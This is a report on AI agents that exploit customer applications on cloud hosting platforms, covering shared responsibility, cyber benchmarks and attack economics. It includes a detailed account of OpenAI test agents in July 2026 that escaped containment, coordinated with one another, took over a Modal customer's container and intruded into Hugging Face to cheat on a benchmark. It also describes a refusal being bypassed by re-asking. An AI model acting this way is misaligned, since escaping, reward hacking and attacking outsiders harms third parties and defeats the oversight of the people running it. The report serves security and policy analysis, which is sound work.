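# AI agents that exploit flaws in customers' code on cloud hosting platforms: security and liability

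## Hosting platforms, their customers and AI agents

Cloud hosting platforms are companies that run other people's software on machines they control. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the best known; Modal, Railway, Vercel and Replit are younger and smaller. Their customers write some of that software and install the rest ready-made, and attackers look for flaws in both. AI agents now look for them too. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal. It can find and exploit a flaw in a customer's application without a person directing each step, and the attack sometimes harms others besides the customer.

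In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, according to OpenAI. One agent broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal and used it to launch the attack on Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). The customer had published an endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that the agent had not compromised Modal's platform or its isolation, meaning the barriers between one customer's application and everything else.

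If he is right, Modal's machines worked as designed and Hugging Face still came under attack from them. The customer could have prevented this by requiring a login, Modal by refusing to publish an endpoint without one, and OpenAI by containing its agents better or noticing sooner that they had got out. It is harder to decide who should pay for the damage, because a victim in Hugging Face's position may have no contract with the customer whose application let the agent through.

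### What a platform runs, and who controls it

Every platform runs on physical infrastructure such as buildings, servers and cables. Each server has a host system, the operating system that divides the machine among customers. A workload is a single running application or job, and isolation keeps it from reaching other workloads, the host system or the control plane. The control plane is the set of systems the platform uses to create, configure and delete workloads, so an intruder who takes control of it can act on many customers at once. The platform is responsible for all of this.

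The customer is responsible for the layers above it. To the platform, the customer's own code is third-party code, and so are the components the customer installs, such as a web framework or a ready-made chat interface. The customer also chooses settings, such as which parts of the application strangers can reach and where the workload may open connections (its outbound access). Keys are harder to assign to one side. An application needs passwords and API keys for its databases and outside services, and customers often supply these as environment variables, which are settings the application receives when it starts. The customer owns the keys but the platform stores them, and either can lose them.

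Some platforms are themselves customers of another platform. CloudBees, a software company, runs one of its products on AWS, and its *Shared responsibility model* divides the duties among AWS, CloudBees and the customer. AWS secures the data centres and the virtualization layer, CloudBees configures what it rents from AWS and looks after its own application, and the customer configures the product.

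How much of the software stack a platform controls depends on what it sells. A customer who rents a virtual machine gets the equivalent of a bare computer and, under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, must do all the security configuration on it. With managed application hosting, the customer supplies the application and the platform supplies the environment it runs in, a split that Render's *Shared Responsibility Model* and Vercel's *Shared Responsibility Model* both set out. A code-execution sandbox is an isolated environment for running unvetted code, very often code that a language model has just written. Sandboxes are now a large business, and Modal reports a total of 3 billion sandboxes of its own as of October 2026.

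| Type of hosting | Examples | The platform looks after | The customer looks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented virtual machine | AWS (its EC2 service) | Hardware, host system, virtualization | Operating system inside the machine, its patches, all applications, firewall settings |
| Managed application hosting | Render, Vercel | The above, plus the operating system and the software that runs the customer's code | Application code, its settings, access rights, secrets |
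| Code-execution sandbox | Modal | Isolation from the host and from other workloads, patches to the platform | What runs inside, which endpoints are open, limits on outbound access |

According to Modal's *Networking and security*, a new sandbox accepts no incoming connections but can open connections to any public address until the customer restricts it. E2B, another sandbox provider, also leaves outbound access on unless the customer turns it off. The isolation mainly protects the host and the other customers on it, and gives the rest of the internet much less protection.

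### Shared responsibility and shared fate

The shared responsibility model is the cloud industry's standard way to divide security work between providers and customers. In AWS's wording, the provider handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. Whoever can change a layer has to secure it, so AWS patches its infrastructure and the customer patches the operating system and applications on the rented machine.

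Fly.io is a hosting platform that runs each customer's software in a small virtual machine. Its *Shared responsibility model* divides responsibility more exactly than most, at the virtualization boundary. The customer is responsible for everything inside the machine, including system libraries the customer may never have looked at. Fly.io promises secure defaults and warnings about the dangerous options. Modal leaves customers to decide which endpoints they expose and how those endpoints check who is calling, which is the decision that went wrong in July.

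The principle is harder to justify at Replit, whose own AI agent writes the customer's application. Replit takes responsibility for generating the code, but the customer has to review it for security and is responsible for it afterwards. Replit also detects vulnerable components in published applications and alerts the customer, who must then fix them. This is reasonable for an experienced programmer, but someone who came to Replit because they cannot program can't meaningfully review the code.

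Trent goes further in *The Shared Responsibility Model Is a Shared Blame Model* (2026), arguing that the line between provider and customer is clean "only on the slide". The provider designs the screens and defaults through which the customer makes every choice, and it earns more when customers get started quickly. He concedes that no provider can know each customer's business and that strict defaults get in the way of legitimate uses. His objection is strongest where a safer default would barely inconvenience honest customers, and an endpoint that runs code for any stranger looks like such a case. Modal lists a setting that blocks unauthenticated endpoints among its security features, but how much such a setting helps depends largely on whether it is on by default.

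Google Cloud concedes part of this, arguing that shared responsibility "stops short" of getting customers better security because each service has its own options, most breaches come directly from misconfiguration, and the division of duties is often unclear during an incident. Under its alternative, "shared fate", Google supplies deployment code with its recommended security settings already on. It also works with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz, and customers can show them data about their own security when asking for a quote. Google therefore does more to prevent breaches but does not take on the loss, since the customer still has to buy the insurance.

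Throughout the model, a list of security tasks does not determine who pays when a task goes undone, though providers sometimes specify who bears certain costs. Vercel, for example, makes customers responsible for the costs of malicious traffic.

### Flaws, unsafe settings and leaked credentials

People tend to call any way into an application a vulnerability, which blurs who is answerable for it.

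A flaw is a mistake in code that lets an outsider do something the maker never intended. A flaw the maker does not yet know about is a zero-day, and the customer has no fix to install. Once someone publishes the flaw, usually with a fix, it is a known flaw. By then the maker has mostly done its duty, and the customer becomes responsible for dealing with the flaw.

An unsafe setting can leave software open to attack even when the software works as designed. Responsibility falls on the customer who chose the setting, or arguably on the platform if it was a default the customer never chose.

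A leaked credential can let an attacker in even when the software and its settings have no flaws. Responsibility then depends on who leaked it, which may be the customer who pasted it into public code or the platform that stored it badly. Leaks of the first kind are common. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency team, relayed a BleepingComputer report in August 2026 that more than 9,300 publicly exposed AWS access keys still worked.

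The Modal case shows how hard it can be to separate vulnerable code from unsafe settings. Bubna spoke of vulnerable code that the customer had written, while Modal's description of an endpoint without a login sounds more like an unsafe setting. Modal's table makes the customer responsible for both, but the difference could matter to a court asking whether the platform should have offered, or imposed, a safer choice. OpenAI found that the agents in that attack also used credentials that other companies had left publicly exposed. Closing the endpoint would therefore have removed only one of their resources.

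Flaws in third-party software accounted for 44.5% of the entry routes that attackers used on Google Cloud in the second half of 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). Weak or missing credentials, which are not quite the same as leaked ones, accounted for 27.2% and misconfiguration for 21%. Google adds that none of the software exploits breached its own core infrastructure. Six months earlier, software flaws accounted for 2.9%, credentials for 47.1% and misconfiguration for 29.4%.

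Google suggests that its safer defaults may have closed the easy routes and pushed attackers towards software flaws. That may be right, but these figures are shares of a total, so when one share grows fifteenfold the others must shrink, even if the other routes are no better defended. Google Cloud also gives figures from its incident-response teams at Mandiant, which cover major cloud and online-software environments generally. In those figures, attackers exploited vulnerabilities in 2% of cases, while identity problems such as phishing and stolen logins were behind 83%. The mix evidently depends on whose incidents are counted. The first set is the closer match for code that customers deploy on a platform, because it covers applications running on Google's own rented machines and clusters.

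### The five parties

Five parties might have prevented a given attack. The AI developer trains the model behind the agent. The operator starts the agent, and can be a business, a criminal or the AI developer itself. The customer deployed the workload that the agent breaks into, and the hosting platform runs it. The maintainer, who may be a large company or a volunteer, writes and updates a component that the customer installed.

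In July OpenAI was both the AI developer and the operator. It trained the models, turned off some of their safeguards for the test, and ran them. Many later cases are likely to be more complicated. When a criminal runs an agent on someone else's model, the operator is the obvious wrongdoer but may be impossible to find or unable to pay, so a victim will seek compensation from the other four parties.

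The shared responsibility model covers two of the five. Dave Vellante and Krista Case argue in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) that it cannot simply carry over to AI agents, because cloud computing divided duties by layer, whereas agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. They want a new model to settle who can stop an agent, who can prove what it did and who pays. Those are the right questions, and a company that deploys an agent can settle them in advance with its suppliers. But an agent that breaks in from outside involves parties who have made no such agreement. The tables that Modal and Replit publish have no column for the developer or operator of an intruding agent.

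### Four kinds of spillover

Spillover is harm that a compromised workload causes to anyone other than the customer who deployed it. There are four kinds, which require different defences.

An attacker can use the workload to attack outsiders, as OpenAI's agent is documented to have done from Modal. This kind of attack requires only a place to run code and an internet connection. The attacker doesn't have to break through any barrier, so Bubna's statement about isolation can be true even though isolation did not protect Hugging Face. Limiting outbound access would help more than strengthening isolation.

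Because customers share machines and networks, a compromised application can cause neighbouring workloads to slow down or fail. *Incident Report*, by Dunnagan and Chen, describes such a case at Railway on December 16, 2025. Attackers used a known flaw in the web framework Next.js to get into applications whose owners had not yet updated, and used them to mine cryptocurrency. The mining consumed enough computing power to degrade performance in fewer than 10% of all workloads on Railway, and the problem took about four hours to fix. Many of the affected customers had presumably done nothing wrong. Railway had learned of the flaw on December 3, and had filtered traffic against it and warned the customers it found running vulnerable versions. Dunnagan and Chen do not mention an AI agent.

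The attacker can also cross from the workload into the platform. On August 27, 2026, somebody exploited a flaw in NextChat, a ready-made chat interface that a user had installed on the hosting platform Zeabur, and used it to reach Zeabur's production database. In *Zeabur August 2026 security incident*, Lin mentions no AI agent either, but accepts on Zeabur's behalf that a platform is responsible for limiting what an attacker can reach once a workload is compromised. That is hard to dispute under the shared responsibility model, because although the flaw was in the user's part of the stack, the internal network and the over-powerful keys that the attacker found on it were Zeabur's.

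Finally, an attacker can steal keys and use them elsewhere. In October 2026 an intruder at Railway decrypted stored variables belonging to at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that thieves then ran up roughly $740,000 of unauthorized AI usage. Cooper blamed "an unauthorized third party" in his first announcement, *Security Disclosure* (2026). He did not mention an AI agent, and he linked the theft to a series of attacks on platforms that aimed at AI providers.

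TechRadar traces the Railway theft to a zero-day in Railway's own build systems, so it did not start with a compromised workload. The Zeabur attack did, and it led to the same kind of loss. The variables stolen from Zeabur included customers' keys for AI services, and Lin writes that Zeabur confirmed the break-in only after someone reported that their API key was being abused.

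## How agents find and exploit flaws in deployed applications

Most of the spillover described so far began when somebody got into a single customer's application. An application on a hosting platform usually has a public address so that its users can reach it, and strangers can send requests to that address too. An attacker needs only a flaw, an unsafe setting or a leaked key to get in this way, not access to the platform itself.

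### The working loop

An agent first looks for services reachable from the internet. It works out what software each one runs from page layouts, error messages and the version numbers that many programs display, then guesses what might be wrong. For example, the version may have a published flaw, a page that fetches files may fetch ones it should refuse, or an administrator's page may have no login. To test a guess, the agent sends a request that should get a different response if the guess is right. Depending on the response, it follows up, changes the guess or moves on.

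Much of the skill in exploiting an application lies in combining small weaknesses. For example, an error page might reveal where the application keeps its files, and a download feature might return any file whose location the visitor knows. The error page looks trivial on its own, and the download feature is hard to abuse without knowing where the files are. An agent that uses both may be able to download a settings file that contains a database password.

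*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) describes one run of the loop in detail. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started from an input that crashed only a test build of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers. The agent confirmed that the same input produced a harmless error on the ordinary build, worked out which property of the input caused the crash, and built a variant that made the ordinary build read memory it should not have. It then tried to read a protected file directly and failed, so it used what it had learned from the memory to take control of the program and get the file. Several of V8's usual protections were off during this run, and GPT-5.4 could not complete the attack with them on.

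An ordinary automated scanner also finds exposed services and identifies their software, far faster and more cheaply than an agent. But people have to write its checks in advance, usually for published flaws, and it has no check for a mistake that exists only in one customer's code. An agent can see how that code responds and then write a new test for it.

An agent can also switch to a different flaw partway through an attack. In the ExploitGym tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took control of 226 targets, and in 69 of them it used a flaw other than the one Wang and colleagues had given it. Agents that switched had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally an agent judged the assigned flaw unusable and searched the code for a new one. The model may have learned about some of these flaws in training, since the targets were old versions of public software.

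Agents also give up too early. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after deciding, sometimes wrongly, that a flaw was not exploitable. A sensible attacker would use a scanner to choose targets and an agent to attack them.

### How researchers measure the ability

Researchers test agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed test of success. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can trigger a known flaw. ExploitGym, from an overlapping team, tests whether an agent can use a flaw it can already trigger to gain control of the program. *CVE-Bench* (2025) covers web applications. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for one of them, "The Last Ones".

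| Test | The agent's task | What counts as success | Size | Recent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw, given a description and the source code | An input crashes the version from before the fix but not the fixed one | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects | GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6% (June 2026); GLM-5.3 84.5%, Claude Mythos 5 83.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6% (August 2026) |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into an attack that runs unauthorized code | The agent retrieves a protected secret by way of the assigned flaw | 898 flaws, or 869 in a revised version | GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, Claude Opus 5 22.0% (September 2026) |
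| CVE-Bench | Exploit a web application, with or without a description of the flaw | The attack causes a specified kind of harm, such as running code on the server | 40 critical flaws | GPT-5.3-Codex 90% (February 2026) |
| The Last Ones | Carry an attack through a simulated company network | Number of steps completed, out of 32 | 10 runs per model | GLM-5.2 stalled after about step 11 (July 2026) |

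CyberGym no longer distinguishes between the leading models. The best score in the original paper was 22%, on a task that takes human experts about five hours working from public reports. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to verified defenders, scored 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The August scores reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* are within a percentage point of one another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that nearly saturated tests had hidden how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

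CyberGym also covers only memory errors, mostly in programs written in C and C++. Customers tend to write web applications in languages that prevent most such errors, so a high score is stronger evidence about the components underneath an application than about the customer's own code. CyberGym also gives the agent a description of the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the agent to find the flaw, prove it and write the fix, for 920 flaws in 139 projects.

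Agents are further from a perfect score on ExploitGym. The September scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model. The best result in the original paper, in May 2026, was 157 of 898 tasks (17%), by Mythos Preview. Better models explain only part of the rise since then. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of the tasks in May, when each agent had two hours per task, and 26% in figures that OpenAI published a month later, probably because the set-up was more generous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its current runs limit how much text the model may produce instead of how long it may work. Extra time helps strong models. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress within 30 minutes.

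These ExploitGym figures from May are all for programs with their standard defences turned off. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences on and repeated the successful attacks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Old protections with fairly low overhead stopped most of the attacks, but 45 working exploits against defended software is still a lot.

Models may also score well on these tests by recalling published flaws. On ExploitBench, a related test built on 41 past flaws in V8, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw from memory. On a version that OpenAI built from flaws published after the model's training data ended, Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original. The scoring may differ between the two versions, because the original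 gives partial credit and OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full code execution. Even so, scores on old flaws seem to be a poor guide to how well a model can exploit new ones.

CVE-Bench is the closest of these tests to what customers put on a hosting platform. Its applications include content-management systems and AI tools, and every flaw has a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists results that rise from at most 12.5% in March 2025 to 90% in February 2026. The 90% covers 34 of the 40 tasks and uses the original version of the test, in which auditors later found faults, so it may somewhat overstate the model's ability. OpenAI has since retired CVE-Bench as saturated.

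AISI's ranges test what an agent can do after it breaks in. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four connected networks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then made no further progress. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. The strongest current models do better on long tasks of this kind. Irregular, a security lab that tests models for AI developers, found that GPT-6 Astra could complete nine of ten multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%.

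None of these scores is an upper limit. Anthropic called Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 its strongest cyber models when it released them, and on November 9 it replaced both with the models described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What the tests leave out

AISI notes that its test ranges have no active defenders and that an agent is not penalized for setting off alerts. In a real attack, an intruder may set off only a few alerts before someone blocks its address or takes the application offline.

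Most of the tests also give the agent a lot of information about the target. CyberGym and ExploitGym supply the source code and a description of the flaw, but an attacker usually cannot read a customer's private code and has to infer its behaviour from outside. CVE-Bench has a more realistic setting that withholds the description, but it covers only 40 applications.

The benchmarks also test less than a full intrusion. A CyberGym task ends when the agent causes a crash, and an ExploitGym task ends when it obtains one protected secret from a known place. An intruder still has to find something worth taking, get it out and avoid notice for long enough to use it.

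These gaps matter less for small customers of hosting platforms than for banks. A hobbyist's chat application has no security team, and it may run with an unsafe setting that an attacker can use without an exploit. Some of the tests' omissions also make the agents' scores too low. In the ExploitGym paper, each agent had one attempt per task, general instructions and no specialist tools. All the runs together, including some longer than two hours, solved 239 tasks, while no single agent solved more than 157 within two hours.

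OpenAI's security experts asked GPT-6 Astra to break into current versions of a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it but gave it no ideas, and it could use up to 64 helper agents. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and had a working attack after 29 hours, though on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

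Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 86 successes in 226 challenges on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the flaws let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database, which is much closer than a browser to what hosting customers depend on. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own browser result unless the two companies define "hardened" differently or the longer run explains the difference.

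OpenAI and Anthropic ran most of these tests with their safeguards off, so the models can do much less for someone with an ordinary account. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any ExploitGym task, and in 88% of the tasks the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has the cyber safeguards and is open to anyone, and as Mythos, which organizations have to apply to use.

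### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards of this kind depend on the AI developer running the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it privately, where the developer cannot monitor it or cut off access. Training the model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because the operator can often undo that training. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

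The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones therefore roughly indicates how long defenders have before an unsupervised version of today's capability is available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap on cyber tasks at six to seven months as of October 16, 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In July, AISI estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened since July.

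Finding a flaw and exploiting it are partly separate abilities, so a single figure can't show how well a model does each. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but in a six-hour test it completed 130 ExploitGym tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. Anthropic found the same difference in Claude Opus 5, which improved at finding flaws but remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Z.ai at first restricted GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, GLM-5.3 was Epoch AI's top-ranked open-weight model.

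### Evidence from real attacks

Benchmarks measure what agents can do, while incident data record actual attacks, usually without showing whether an agent carried them out. Google Cloud reported a fifteenfold rise in the share of break-ins through third-party software, but the actual increase may be smaller. The starting figure, 2.9%, is also the one Google Cloud gives for remote code execution alone (flaws that let an outsider run code), and that share rose to 13.6%. If the earlier total counted only those flaws, the like-for-like increase is nearly fivefold. The data also cover only a subset of the activity that Google observed.

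Google Cloud found that attackers mostly used known flaws, and that the time between publication and mass exploitation had shrunk from weeks to days. After a flaw in React Server Components, a popular web technology, became public in December 2025, attackers were installing cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours. Google Cloud does not mention AI agents in those attacks, and the attackers could have used ordinary scripts.

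Attackers first exploited a 2026 flaw in Marimo, an open-source notebook for writing and running Python code, within ten hours of the flaw's publication. Researchers later linked activity involving the flaw to AI agents, but this does not establish that an agent made the first attack. Speed alone is weak evidence of an agent, because people with ordinary tools can also move that quickly when a flaw is easy to exploit.

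Other cases have more direct evidence of AI use. Google Cloud describes attackers who used language models to automate their search for credentials as they moved from a developer's computer to full control of a cloud account. It calls the techniques AI-assisted, which suggests that people still directed the attack. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. There is also documented evidence of an agent in the July intrusion. According to Axios' *Scoop*, OpenAI's agents were trying to solve ExploitGym at the time.

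### When a small customer is worth attacking

A target is worth attacking only if *V* > *C/p*, where *V* is what success is worth to the attacker, *C* is the cost of the attempt and *p* is the chance of success.

Suppose an attacker tries to break into the applications of 10,000 small customers, and 2% of the attempts succeed. Each break-in is worth $200, perhaps because it provides free computing power or an API key that the attacker can use or sell. The attacker gains $40,000 from 200 break-ins whether people or AI agents make the attempts, but the costs are very different.

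| Who or what makes the attempt | Cost per attempt | Smallest target worth attacking | Cost of 10,000 attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled person, four hours at $100 | $400 | $20,000 | $4,000,000 | Loss of $3,960,000 |
| An expensive agent | $35 | $1,750 | $350,000 | Loss of $310,000 |
| A cheap agent | $1.50 | $75 | $15,000 | Profit of $25,000 |

The success rate, the value and the wage are invented, but the agents' costs are close to real ones. An ExploitGym attempt with GPT-5.5 cost about $35 on average, and AISI put the cost of a long run on its range at $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

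The cheap agent is unlikely to be as good as the expensive one, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on AISI's range. If the cheap agent's success rate were 0.5%, the attacker would earn $10,000 and spend $15,000. A scanner can make the expensive agent profitable. If all 200 vulnerable customers were among 1,000 who run a particular component, and a scan costing next to nothing picked out those 1,000, the attacker would spend $35,000 to earn the same $40,000.

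An attacker can also develop an exploit for a flaw in a popular component once and reuse it. Epoch AI reported on October 29, 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. At that price, an exploit for a component with 10,000 installations would add ten cents to the cost of each attempt. Reuse made popular components worth attacking long before agents existed. Agents probably make more difference to the code that customers write themselves, where each target needs fresh work and obscurity used to offer some protection.

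A small customer's value to an intruder also includes whatever the intruder can reach from its workload. At Zeabur, one user's chat interface gave access to the platform's production database. If one break-in in 500 gave access to something worth $1 million, the average break-in would be worth $2,200 instead of $200, and even the $35 agent would make a profit without a scan. Better isolation therefore makes customers less attractive targets and limits the damage from a break-in.

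The formula leaves out some costs that agents may not reduce. An attacker still risks arrest and has to turn stolen keys or computing power into money. Selling what was stolen in 200 small thefts may also be harder than selling what was stolen in one large theft. These costs raise the threshold, but they would have to be large to bring it back to $20,000.

### Defenders can run the same agents

A customer can use an agent to look for flaws in its own code before an attacker does, and it has some advantages over the attacker. The customer can supply the source code, the agent doesn't need to hide, and fixing a flaw requires less than building a full exploit. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and patch security bugs, had a top score of 80.36% on November 5, at $3.66 per test. GPT-6 Sol scored 77.98% for $1.34, in about 12 minutes. Open-source maintainers can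 benefit too. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws that it identified in 269 open-source projects.

AI developers are trying to set access rules that favour defence. At launch, GPT-6 Astra reviewed and patched code for ordinary users but refused to write exploits, even to prove that a flaw was real. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a test of how well models find serious flaws and report them clearly. The specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse on it than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. Small customers may therefore be able to get a useful check of their code without a restricted model.

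Checking for flaws is worth the money for customers with much to lose. A customer who faces a 2% chance of losing $2,000 has an expected loss of $40, so a $4 check is worth buying if it removes more than a tenth of the risk. But the check only helps if it catches the flaw that the attacker would find and someone installs the fix before the attack. Many customers who installed a ready-made application and forgot about it will neither run the check nor install the fix.

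Incentives are also a problem, because the $2,000 includes only the customer's own losses. If a break-in would cost the customer $100 and everyone else $1 million, the customer's expected loss is $2, so the customer has no financial reason to buy the $4 check.

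## A customer's open endpoint used to attack Hugging Face, July 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents using one customer's application to attack somebody else. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal have each published an account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a fourth account, from outside these companies, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organization that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. All four accounts agree that AI agents carried out the attack, but they describe the weak point on Modal differently, which matters for deciding who was at fault.

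### From OpenAI's test to an application on Modal

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and no model has solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but on July 8 some reached the internet. About 1,200 agents also found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

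Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. Hugging Face hosts datasets as well as models, and the agents guessed that it held material about the benchmark. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues agree, but they think most of the agents were more interested in how the scoring worked than in stealing answers. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, 97 showed an interest in the scoring software and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. These counts are rough because an AI model classified the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

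Either way, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get files that probably had little resale value. Nobody applying the previous section's formula to these files would have predicted an attack on this scale.

On the morning of July 9, agents took over an application on Modal that belonged to CyberGym, the benchmark that ExploitGym builds on. The application compiled and ran code sent to its endpoint, which anyone on the internet could use without logging in, according to Modal. OpenAI says an agent gained root access (full administrative control) inside the customer's container, the isolated environment in which the application ran.

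The agents already had some internet access, but the container was more convenient. From it they could run scripts, send requests that required a login and collect the results. It also helped when Hugging Face was blocking direct connections. The site had rejected some agents as bots because they connected from an OpenAI server. The agents also used the container to try leaked credentials on other services, forward traffic and pass files to one another.

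The container also held credentials for sending email. One agent considered using them to ask the owner of a private dataset for access, and asked the other agents to consent or object. Wijk and colleagues report that ethical objections stopped the plan. Most of the agents' ethical doubts that week, however, did not stop them from acting.

### How a dataset let the agents into Hugging Face

Working from the container on Modal, the agents found a way into Hugging Face through the software it uses to process users' datasets.

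The agents needed a user account to upload a dataset. On July 10 one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face, confirmed that the credentials allowed uploads, and shared them with the others. Whoever published the credentials made the first mistake, but Hugging Face hosted the dataset and could have searched it for its own keys.

Hugging Face runs servers called workers that automatically read uploaded datasets, partly so that visitors can preview them. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to open files on its own disk and return their contents. These included the worker's environment variables, which contained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. The agents had not yet run any code on the worker, but that afternoon they used another flaw, a template injection, in which software treats an outsider's text as instructions.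 This let them run commands on a worker, and they soon repeated the attack on others.

Although the dataset came from a user's account, Hugging Face had written or chosen the software that processed it, so under the shared responsibility model Hugging Face was responsible for fixing these flaws. Both Modal's and Hugging Face's machines ran a stranger's code. On Modal, the code ran in a container that was isolated for that purpose and whose owner had invited strangers to submit code. Hugging Face's workers were never supposed to run the agents' code, and they had access to valuable credentials when they did.

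### What the agents reached and what they took

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* is an animated replay of the attack that covers 17,613 actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day.

| Date | Recorded actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Agents take over the application on Modal |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Agents find and share Hugging Face users' credentials |
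| July 11 | 7,677 | Agents read files on Hugging Face's workers, then run commands on them |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Agents gain control in further clusters and download private benchmark files |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Agents alter a private code repository; Hugging Face shuts them out |

The total of about 17,600 actions, often cited as the size of the break-in at Hugging Face, includes 4,914 (28%) from July 9 and 10, before the agents got into any worker. The total may also leave out activity by agents that reached Hugging Face by another route. Skybrian's blog post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's explanation that it recovered the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, and those logs may not cover other routes.

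According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's workers and gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They also had the equivalent of administrator access to one connected cluster (a group of machines that a company manages as a unit) and started a workload with far-reaching privileges in another. They reached this level of access less than 13 hours after the first command on a single worker.

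The agents downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal messaging system and virtual private network (VPN), which lets approved machines join the company's internal network from outside. They used the VPN credentials to connect the unrelated customer's container on Modal to that network, which got them around the protection on the code repositories.

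The agents then changed a private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's code. The proposal set off an automated check that ran some of the agents' code, but nobody merged the change and it never reached the live service.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and says the company checked its published software packages and found them clean. The company's later timeline, quoted by Axios, says the only customer assets the agents accessed were benchmark solutions in five datasets. OpenAI also describes agents copying rows from private datasets into public ones, though these may have been among those five.

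Some of the stolen material stayed public long after the attack. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how investigators followed chains of shortened web links that agents had used to store and pass on code. They reassembled more than 80,000 pieces, some of which contained Hugging Face keys. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July and knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this set of links until the investigators reported it in September.

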